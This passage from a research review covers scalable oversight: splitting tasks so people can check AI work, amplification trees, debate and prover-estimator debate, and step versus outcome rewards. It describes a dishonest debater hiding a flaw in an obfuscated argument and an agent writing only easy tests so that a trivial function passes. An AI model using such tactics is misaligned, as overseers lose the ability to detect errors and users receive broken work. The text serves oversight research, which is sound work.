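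The developers' intuitions about how to split the task were sometimes wrong. For the placebo question, they had also added steps based on how they read a paper themselves, which was to list the trial's patient groups and check whether any received a placebo. The record showed that these steps contributed almost nothing. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% of the yes-or-no answers right, so that question hardly needed a language model, though the search was poor at describing the placebo. The developers always had the correct answers, so they were diagnosing known errors. These results do not show whether someone without the answers would have noticed that anything was wrong.

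### Which splits help people make repairs?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured how much splitting a program into smaller pieces helps people repair it. They gave 30 Python programmers faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. The group worked for 177 hours in total.

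Before a programmer saw a program, a model rewrote it as several short functions, each with a name and a description of its subtask. The new version had to give the same outputs as the old one on the test cases, so the rewriting rearranged the program without fixing it. Wen and colleagues call the usefulness of such a split its assistive value, and define it as

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

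Here $A_d$ is the split program, $A_d^t$ is the programmer's version after working on it for time $t$, and $\text{eval}$ is the share of tests that version passes. The integral adds up this share over the period $T$, so a split scores well if people can fix the program early. Suppose two people each have an hour to fix a program that passes 40% of its tests, and both get it to pass all of them. The integral is $0.4 \times 20 + 1 \times 40 = 48$ for the person who finds the fix after 20 minutes, and $0.4 \times 50 + 1 \times 10 = 30$ for the one who finds it after 50.

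To learn which splits have a high value, Wen and colleagues had people repair versions of programs that were split in different ways and say what had helped or hindered them. They then added five pairs of better and worse splits, with these comments, to GPT-4's instructions as examples. GPT-4 criticised a first attempt at splitting a new program, produced revised versions, and chose the one it predicted would help most.

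With these splits, experts fully repaired 90% of the programs, compared with 56.7% with the originals. Non-experts went from 30% to 63.3%, slightly more than experts had managed with the originals. Splitting also cut the time non-experts took to reach programs that passed 68% of the tests from 40 minutes to 12, and experts worked 2.4 times as fast. The gains came mostly from hard problems, and splitting made little difference for programs that non-experts could already repair in under 25 minutes.

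One of the programs shows why splitting helped. The original handled two exceptional cases in a single long condition. The split version gave each case its own named function, which made it easy to see that the program handled two exceptions and missed a third.

Wen and colleagues also tried a mechanical rule that moved every loop and condition into its own function. It helped less than the learned splits, so cutting a program into more pieces was not enough on its own. When people were shown two splits and asked which would be more helpful, they chose correctly 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 with the five examples chose correctly 78.1% of the time. People's preference for a way of splitting a task is therefore weak evidence that it helps.

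Contest problems are an unusually favourable case because the problem statement specifies exactly what the program must do and hidden tests determine whether it does. Wen and colleagues did not test programs chosen for subtle errors that people tend to overlook, so they leave open whether splitting would help with those.

### Steps the agent took, or things the result must satisfy?

Agents make many errors of that kind. Many agents already present their work as a list of the steps they took, so that users can check it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent, in three studies of 12 people each.

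In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow every step in text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often (six times) because the agent could not find the price for children and used an estimate. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

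The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots as evidence. The third format was a list of the answer's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. It left out the order of events. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. They took nearly nine minutes per task with the list and about six and a half with the other two. These figures are only suggestive, because each format was tested on a different set of three tasks and the researchers wrote the summaries by hand, whereas automatic summaries could contain errors of their own.

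Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a weakness of splitting work by steps. Looking up prices, adding them and comparing the totals is a sensible plan, and each step may look fine even when the answer depends on a price the agent made up. The agent can disclose this in a list of assumptions. Similarly, the owner of the recipe site from the first section of this report learns little from "edited the account page, ran the tests", but much more from "closing an account deletes the cook's recipes; assumed that other people's comments should go too".

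For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the list. People found errors faster with it than with the ordinary display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but a checklist that makes people more confident in their mistakes is a hazard.

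### Comparing replies claim by claim

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between two replies to the same message. The annotator normally sees both replies in full, side by side. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for usually treating this display as an implementation detail, although it affects the data they train on.

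In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a display that uses GPT-4 to split each sentence of the two replies into claims with one piece of information each. For instance, a sentence about an actor who "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. The display fades claims that have little to do with the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two replies. Annotators can still open the full text.

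In the main study, 160 people recruited online each chose the more helpful of two replies, five times with the split display and five times with the ordinary one. Shi and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if it matched the one recorded in a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. Accuracy rose from 61.6% with the ordinary display to 66.3% with the split one, and each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain is modest, given that guessing would give 50%. "Accurate" here means agreeing with other people about what is helpful, which is less definite than passing a test.

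The gain rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues excluded participants who had reported complete certainty. A confident annotator has probably already noticed a decisive difference, while an unsure one still has to remember two long texts and search them for differences, much of which the display does for them. Shi and colleagues connect the result with older research on human judgement, which found that breaking a question into parts helps most when people are very uncertain. However, participants reported their confidence after using the display, which may itself have made some of them more certain.

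Shi and colleagues had also simulated annotators with different levels of reliability. If $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ are scores for how helpful the two replies are, the simulated annotator prefers A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta s(A)}}{e^{\beta s(A)} + e^{\beta s(B)}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the annotator picks the better reply. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, an annotator with $\beta = 2$ prefers A about 60% of the time, and one with $\beta = 10$ does so about 88% of the time. When $\beta$ was below 2, scoring the claims separately gave more accurate choices than scoring whole replies. Above 3, splitting alone no longer helped, because the simulated annotators weighted trivial and important claims equally. The fading helps real annotators skip the trivial claims. In a smaller study with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the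 full display and 63% without the fading.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit judgements about tone, style or coherence. A list of claims keeps the information in a reply but discards most of its wording and the way one sentence leads to the next. For example, a kind reply and a brusque one to someone whose father has just died could make the same five claims about arranging a funeral, and their lists would look nearly identical. One participant worried that people might analyse the claims and never read the text as a whole. Several others preferred the ordinary display for simple questions, where they found the extra information distracting.

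### When no piece contains the question

The previous section's Google DeepMind study of fact-checking found that people and an AI assistant together could do better than either alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extends to other kinds of work. They recruited more than 420 people without relevant expertise and used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025 well behind today's best.

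In one condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, and answered them all. When its confidence in an answer was below 0.8, a person also answered that subtask. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. Xu and colleagues tried this on questions where the model was least confident. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 122 test questions, using the majority answer when several people responded.

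| Questions | Number | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts on the web | 20 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| Understanding long texts | 16 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning problems | 46 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 17 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 82.4 |
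| All | 122 | 35.2 | 29.5 | 37.7 |

The clearest success is in finding facts, where people answered almost half of the subtasks and the combined answers were better than those of the people or the model alone. The gain on long texts is less impressive because people answered only 0.5% of those subtasks, so the score is essentially the model's own. Each row covers few questions, and the result for hard academic questions is two correct answers out of eleven.

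In the deception tests, participants read a conversation and judged whether an AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. People working alone were right about half the time, but with subtasks they were never right. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split up the conversation's subject matter, producing subtasks on topics such as gardening advice. None of the subtasks were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people who might have noticed an odd request or a familiar trick had no way to report it.

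Overall, answers built from subtasks were less accurate than people's unaided answers. Xu and colleagues also tried choosing between the human-assisted answer and the model's own, based on which had higher confidence or on a threshold. This raised accuracy with subtasks to about 39%, roughly what the same kind of rule achieved when people worked on undivided questions. So on this set of tasks, splitting questions worked no better than asking people the whole question. Experts might do better, particularly in science, where a layperson may be able to pick a plausible final answer but not supply an intermediate result.

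### Which judgements get easier?

These studies suggest that splitting improves a judgement when the possible fault lies inside one part and the person has a way to check it. Such faults include a false claim, a mishandled exception in a program and a paragraph the model overlooked. On the recipe site, a person could check whether deleting a recipe also removes it from the search results. Splitting helps much less in judging whether the site feels welcoming to a nervous beginner, since that depends on how everything works together. It can do harm when the important question is missing from the list of parts, because people then focus on questions that don't matter.

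Whether splitting work into pieces saves time depends mostly on what people would otherwise have to do. Judging passages is far quicker than reading a whole novel, and a well-split program is quicker to repair than a tangled one. But comparing two short chatbot replies takes longer in pieces, and the checklist that was best for exposing an agent's wrong answers was also the slowest.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from splitting itself. DxHF also fades unimportant claims and links similar ones, and the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study got helpful names and descriptions along with shorter functions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes an experiment that would separate some of these effects. One group would review a claim and its evidence in a single pass, another would check the same kind of evidence piece by piece, and a third would check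 pieces and could also request more evidence. All three would have the same total budget, including the time they spent choosing what to look at. The experiment would count true claims that people reject as well as false ones they accept, since examining many small pieces may make people more suspicious of everything.

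## When do good parts fail to make a good whole?

People can judge every piece of a task correctly and still get the whole task wrong. How often this happens matters for iterated amplification, which relies on the factored cognition hypothesis. Ought (2018) framed the hypothesis as the question of whether people can answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to somebody who doesn't know the big picture. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, add that the pieces should be self-contained, so that each can be solved without knowing about the wider task. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem, for example, need not know that the problem is about physics. Ordinary teamwork is less demanding, because the engineers who separately design a car's battery and its steering all know that they are building a car.

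Researchers call the idealised version of this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *AGISF Week 4* (2023), a summary of a course on AI safety, describes it as people consulting simulations of themselves. A person $H$ has a short time to answer a question $Q$ and can put subquestions to a machine. The machine replies exactly as $H$ would if she had the same short time and the same machine. Each reply may therefore depend on further consultations, which together form a tree. With a limit of $n$ levels, the definition is

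$$\text{HCH}_0(Q) = H(Q), \qquad \text{HCH}_{n+1}(Q) = H(Q;\ \text{HCH}_n)$$

where $H(Q)$ is her unaided answer and $H(Q;\ \text{HCH}_n)$ is her answer when she can consult a tree of $n$ levels. One way to make the hypothesis precise is to say that, for a wide class of hard questions and some fixed, short working time, $\text{HCH}_n$ answers about as well as an able person with unlimited time, provided $n$ is large enough.

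This concerns only what the tree can work out, not whether its answers would still reflect $H$'s judgement. These two aims can conflict. If $H$ refuses to pass along anything she doesn't fully understand, the tree stays closer to her judgement but solves fewer problems.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Goldhaber, Evans and the Ought team had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed over the code and a shared document of notes to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so few could both understand a problem and make progress on it in ten minutes unless an earlier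 player had left them a self-contained piece.

The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but only 25 of the problems had more than five players. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code was still wrong at the end. Finding the error required more understanding of the program than anyone could gain in ten minutes. In a comment on the write-up, one player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes used up the whole turn. This player made the most progress when someone had set out a separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

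Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced. They did not run a rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice. When a reader asked what the experiment implied for factored cognition, Goldhaber replied, "I don't think there's much to conclude". Another important difference from HCH is that each relay player inherited everything earlier players left behind, whereas a person in HCH receives one question and no history.

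### The evidence from human organisations

Some alignment researchers think the poor result was predictable from ordinary working life. Ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could, but they do it by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best solution to a problem with the laser may be a change to the software, and someone who knows only about lasers won't think of it. A business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together often produce a worse one than an owner who knows contract law would, even though both want a good contract and someone could make money by solving this problem.

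These sceptics accept that some work splits well, as production lines show. But they object that amplification has to split almost everything, including the subproblems, and a single subproblem that can't be split can block the whole task.

Defenders argue that copies of one model would be free of office politics, and that developers could work out a good way of dividing labour once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Sceptics answer that most people in a bad bureaucracy are already honest and trying to help, so removing selfish motives may not fix it. They also worry that a large tree would select for persuasive answers. If someone far down the tree sends up an urgent but false warning, each person above may find it compelling enough to pass on. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top.

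These findings are not conclusive for AI. Players in the relay spent much of their time reading, which models do far faster than people. *AGISF Week 4* mentions a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs who had expert help. But one game is little evidence, and the team chose whole moves together instead of dividing up the analysis. The worry about persuasive answers seems more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on reading speed.

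### Can good intentions get lost in a large system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that a very capable tree would do what its members wanted. MIRI published his criticisms in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), with replies from Paul Christiano, first author of the paper on iterated amplification.

Yudkowsky wrote, "Not every system of locally aligned parts has globally aligned output." He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. He gives people outside sensible replies in Chinese without understanding them. Yudkowsky observed that if the room were to order dinner, the man would be "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders". In the same way, a person in a large tree can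 apply her values only to what she understands. If the tree understands something that none of its members do, their decency has no obvious way to affect how the tree uses that understanding.

Yudkowsky imagined a tree whose members each start out knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra in a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He could not see how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus, unless they were blindly following the steps of some larger program. In that case, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

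Christiano called these "legitimate difficulties faced by my proposal", but denied that his argument relied on good parts always making a good whole. He wrote that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", and thought it came from particular optimisation pressures, such as when a system searches hard for whatever wins approval and finds that deceiving the approver works. He planned to start with weak agents that don't search this way, combine them into something more capable without introducing such a search, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out an unaligned search, and that amplification works only if they can avoid this. He thought their ability to avoid it depends on how far cognitive work can be split, which he wanted to settle by experiment.

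The two also discussed how hard it is to check that a system does only what was asked. Someone who asks for a program that solves the Rubik's Cube can easily confirm that it solves cubes, but will find it much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano proposed having a more capable system oversee the weaker one, with access to the weaker system's reasoning. He considered this a hard problem in addition to amplification itself.

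Both men treat their disagreement as a technical one about what groups of limited thinkers can do, rather than one about values. Christiano's reply gives a condition under which the whole would be safe, but it doesn't show that any useful way of splitting work meets that condition. The relay experiment, later the same year, was too small and preliminary to help answer that question.

### How errors grow

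Honest mistakes can also spoil the whole. Let $p(d)$ be the probability that a tree with $d$ levels below the top question gives the right answer. Suppose that each question splits into $k$ subquestions, that all $k$ subanswers must be right, and that the person who splits the question and combines the subanswers does so correctly with probability $q$. If mistakes are independent, then

$$p(d+1) = q \cdot p(d)^k$$

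Take $q = p(0) = 0.99$ and $k = 2$, so that every person in the tree is right 99% of the time.

| Depth | People involved | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.732 |
| 5 | 63 | 0.531 |
| 6 | 127 | 0.279 |

At depth 4, the final answer is right only if all 31 people are right, and the probability of that is $0.99^{31}$, or about 0.73. To reach 90% at that depth, each person would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. To reach 90% at depth 10, each could make only about one mistake in 19,000 steps.

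The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake makes the final answer wrong. In practice, the person combining the answers may notice that one is absurd, or may have several independent ways of reaching the same conclusion. If three people do each step and the majority answer goes forward, the chance of a wrong step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and reliability at depth 4 rises from 0.73 to 0.99. A checker who catches nine mistakes in ten and gets them corrected would raise reliability from 0.73 to 0.97. Voting is less useful when the step is to decide what to ask next, since three sensible people may choose three different questions.

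These repairs work much less well when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose that half of the 1% error rate comes from steps that every copy gets wrong in the same way. Voting among three copies then raises reliability at depth 4 only to 0.85, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 0.86. Copies of a single model are especially likely to share errors because they have the same training and blind spots. A different model or a person may catch some of these errors, but only if their blind spots are different.

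### Judging arguments one step at a time

A later experiment found signs of shared errors among people. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

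The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, with four or more judges on every step. With the settings that worked best, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. When a step passed if the median judge gave it at least 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Arguments with a layer of subclaims did not clearly do better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim, so the experiment doesn't show that further splitting helped. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, because judges disagreed so much.

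Using several judges per step reduced the effect of individual mistakes, but judges tended to believe what they read. On average, they rated most claims, including the false ones, as more likely true than false, so taking the mean of their ratings would have let more false claims through.

Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under one of the less favourable settings. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that its politics excited him. He was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence, because the rules allowed only quotations as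 rebuttals and a quotation could not show that something was absent.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the film argument, someone could have noticed the missing evidence. A harder case, which came up in research on debate between AI systems, is when everyone involved knows that an argument is wrong but nobody can say where. In recursive debate, one side splits its claim into subclaims, the other picks one to challenge, and the process repeats until the dispute is small enough for a human judge to settle. For example, debaters might narrow a dispute over a large piece of code to which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can check without reading the code.

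*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that debate has to split up an AI system's reasoning, which may be short in the system's own terms but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. The hope was that debaters would explore one path through the long version, and that the judge could trust the rest because the opponent had found no weaker point to attack.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report what happened when they tried this with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and give a simple recipe for it in formal logic. Suppose you want to defend a false statement $F$. Pick some statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

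1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Together these imply $F$, so one of them must be false. If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, the first one is. An opponent who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which to attack. You can then defend each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it correct.

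Barnes and Christiano also use the example of RSA-2048, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. A debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it, apart from one and itself. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. A judge might become suspicious here, since factoring is known to be hard. For the physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found no feature that reliably distinguished dishonest arguments from honest ones, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that it is sound, and the other says that it probably contains a mistake but can't find it.

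The problem also affects amplification. Barnes explained in a comment that $H$ might split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree can look just like a good one unless somebody unpacks all of it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for us to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be justifiably confident because she has seen hundreds of similar cases, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

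### Making the debater bet on the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that an opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities that they are true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the last round, when a person judges whether the remaining subclaim is true. The prover's reward in that round is

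$$a\,(v - \hat{p})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimator's probability, $v$ is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is $+1$ if the prover said "too low", $-1$ if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.75. If the prover picks one at random and says its probability is too high, it gains 0.75 a quarter of the time and loses 0.25 the rest of the time. This averages to zero, as does saying "too low". The estimator can still reject the overall claim, because it also gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. It can tell that the four aren't all true, so it gives that combination a probability of 0, whereas treating them as independent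 would give 0.32. In earlier rounds, the prover earns a reward by spotting that the estimator's probability for a claim doesn't fit its probabilities for the parts. Here the probabilities fit, so the prover gains nothing from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low in general, using computation comparable to the prover's. But this comparison leaves out a factor in the estimator's work that grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is now the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few subclaims.

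An honest prover is sure to win only if two further assumptions hold. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion that its way of splitting the problem could raise. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts cause only small errors in the conclusion. Formally, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies find it effective, a few bad ones make no difference, and $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on all $q$ of its subclaims, $\rho$ equals $q$, the worst possible value. The protocol takes much less work than checking the whole argument only when $\rho$ is far below $q$.

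The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments. If the only efficient way to split a problem is unstable, an honest prover can lose, because the rules provide no way to distinguish its argument from a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and also argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. But the protocol offers little help with long chains of reasoning in which every link matters, like the tree in the error calculation.

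The guarantee is a mathematical result, and the main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they joined as authors of the corrected version, released in July 2026. The theorem also assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct. If she misjudges what she wants when she sees one small piece of the task, the protocol will reward the wrong answer.

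### Requirements that belong to the whole

Steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result, because some of what people want depends on how the parts combine. On the recipe site, one page might show a cook's first name, another her town, and a third the school where she runs a baking club. She might be happy with each page but horrified to learn that a stranger could use them together to find her.

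Risk accumulates in a similar way. If an agent makes ten changes to the site, each with an independent 1% chance of losing users' data, the chance of losing some data is nearly 10%. Someone who approves the changes one at a time never sees that figure. But a limit on total risk can at least be divided among the changes. An owner who will accept a total risk of 1% can allow each of the ten changes 0.1%, and the total will stay within the limit whether or not the risks are independent. The same approach works for money and loading times, provided somebody sets the total first.

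Coherence is harder to divide among the parts of a task. In Ought's experiment, one review described a film about a decent woman who puts up with a series of small humiliations until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole gave a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence revealed much about its quality, so it was difficult to support that impression with short quotations. A website can also have ten pages that are each well designed but look as if they belong to different sites.

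One remedy is to ask a separate question about how the parts relate. Barnes and Christiano did this in their debates after finding that a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together gave a false impression. They added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything said in that round, and let the honest debater challenge the other side on it. The judge can then consider the overall impression, but she has to be able to take in everything the question covers, which is the difficulty splitting was supposed to avoid.

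### When specialists can only rule things out

Some tasks need knowledge from several fields at once and can't be split into steps that each need only one specialist. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead uses specialists to rule out answers in their own fields. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. The paper calls a judgement that identifies a wrong answer a complementary label.

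Their method applies to questions with $K$ possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in her field. If she says no, they check whether the AI system had chosen the answer she ruled out. Let $\hat{q}$ be the share of these questions on which it had not. A wrong answer has a 1 in $K-1$ chance of being the one the specialist ruled out, so the system's accuracy can be estimated as

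$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$. This is because a system that is wrong 30% of the time should pick the ruled-out answer in a third of those cases, or 10% overall.

Ruling out one answer gives less information than identifying the right one, so in this example the method would need about 386 complementary labels to match the precision of 100 correct answers. Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard benchmarks for language models, including medical and financial questions, and found that they could evaluate models without knowing the right answers. They also used it to guide an automatic search for better AI agent designs, which improved the agents' performance.

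The estimate describes average accuracy over many questions, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a particular diagnosis is right. The method also requires a list of options that includes the right one, and specialists who are reliable when they say no. A hospital may be able to supply both for some diagnoses. The owner of the recipe site has no such list, because nobody can write down every site she might have wanted.

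## Should training reward each step or the final result?

Anyone who trains an AI system on a task with several parts must decide what to reward. This question mostly doesn't arise in iterated amplification, because the model learns by imitating a person who works with copies of the model. But developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

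Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final result. Under process supervision, people judge the individual steps, or models do so in their place. If $a_i$ is what the model does at step $i$ of $T$, and $s_i$ is the situation in which it does it, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = r(\text{result}), \qquad R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

Developers also have to decide how much of the later reward to credit to an earlier step. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if the rewards from that point on, including the reward for the final result, add up to a high total. It can therefore favour a step that makes a later check easier to pass, even when somebody has judged the step itself.

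Suppose the recipe site needs a function that warns people about nuts. The agent first writes ten tests, each with a recipe and the correct answer, and then writes the function. It earns up to one point for how correct the tests are and up to one more for the share the function passes. An honest attempt at the function might recognise almonds but miss marzipan, and pass seven of ten varied tests. But if the agent chooses ten recipes that all contain nuts, a function that always answers "yes" passes every test.

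| Tests the agent writes | Points for the tests | Points for the function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied recipes | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Only recipes with nuts | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Outcome supervision alone would favour the easy tests by 1 to 0.7, even though the site would then wrongly warn people about nuts in plain rice. The points for the tests do not change this, because a reviewer who checks the easy tests one at a time finds that each is correct.

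### From mathematics to agents

Early comparisons used mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on school-level problems. A model that learned only from final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, and one that learned to imitate worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. The models differed more in how often they reached a right answer through faulty reasoning, as one solution did after stating that there are "2 days in a day". Among correctly answered problems, the model trained on final answers made a mistake along the way in 19.8% of cases and the model trained on worked solutions in 11.4%, although these estimates are noisy.

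Uesato and colleagues expected the gap between rewarding steps and rewarding final results to be larger outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards good steps indirectly. But an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as good, bad or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the marks. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right. When it picked the best of many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of a set of 500 problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

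That experiment used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. Training a model to score well is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the scores of a learned step judge can exploit the judge's quirks without reasoning any better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains that step labels record whether a step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path. Early in their labelling, Lightman and colleagues found that some solutions got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable remarks that made hardly any progress.

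Researchers have recently looked for less resource-intensive or more robust ways to judge steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains step judges without known correct answers, and one version writes out a reason before each verdict. *Real-Time Verification of Embodied Reasoning for Generative Skill Acquisition* (2025) uses a reward model to judge the subtasks that another model has drawn up for a robot and to help choose between competing plans. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with automatic checks, for example of whether a step produces the intended type of output. These checks are harder to fool, but they cannot determine whether the step was a good idea.

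Many "step" rewards also depend a good deal on the final result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that it is hard to judge a single action by an agent as right or wrong, so developers estimate its value from how the task turned out. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), the reward for a step in a mathematical solution includes a discounted bonus if the finished solution is correct. Including the result in this way is fairly harmless when a program can reliably check the answer, but in the nut example it would restore the incentive to write easy tests.

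### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes a training method that gives a step no credit for later rewards. This makes the optimisation myopic, or short-sighted. An overseer supplies the missing foresight by estimating how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and that estimate becomes part of the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $i$ to maximise

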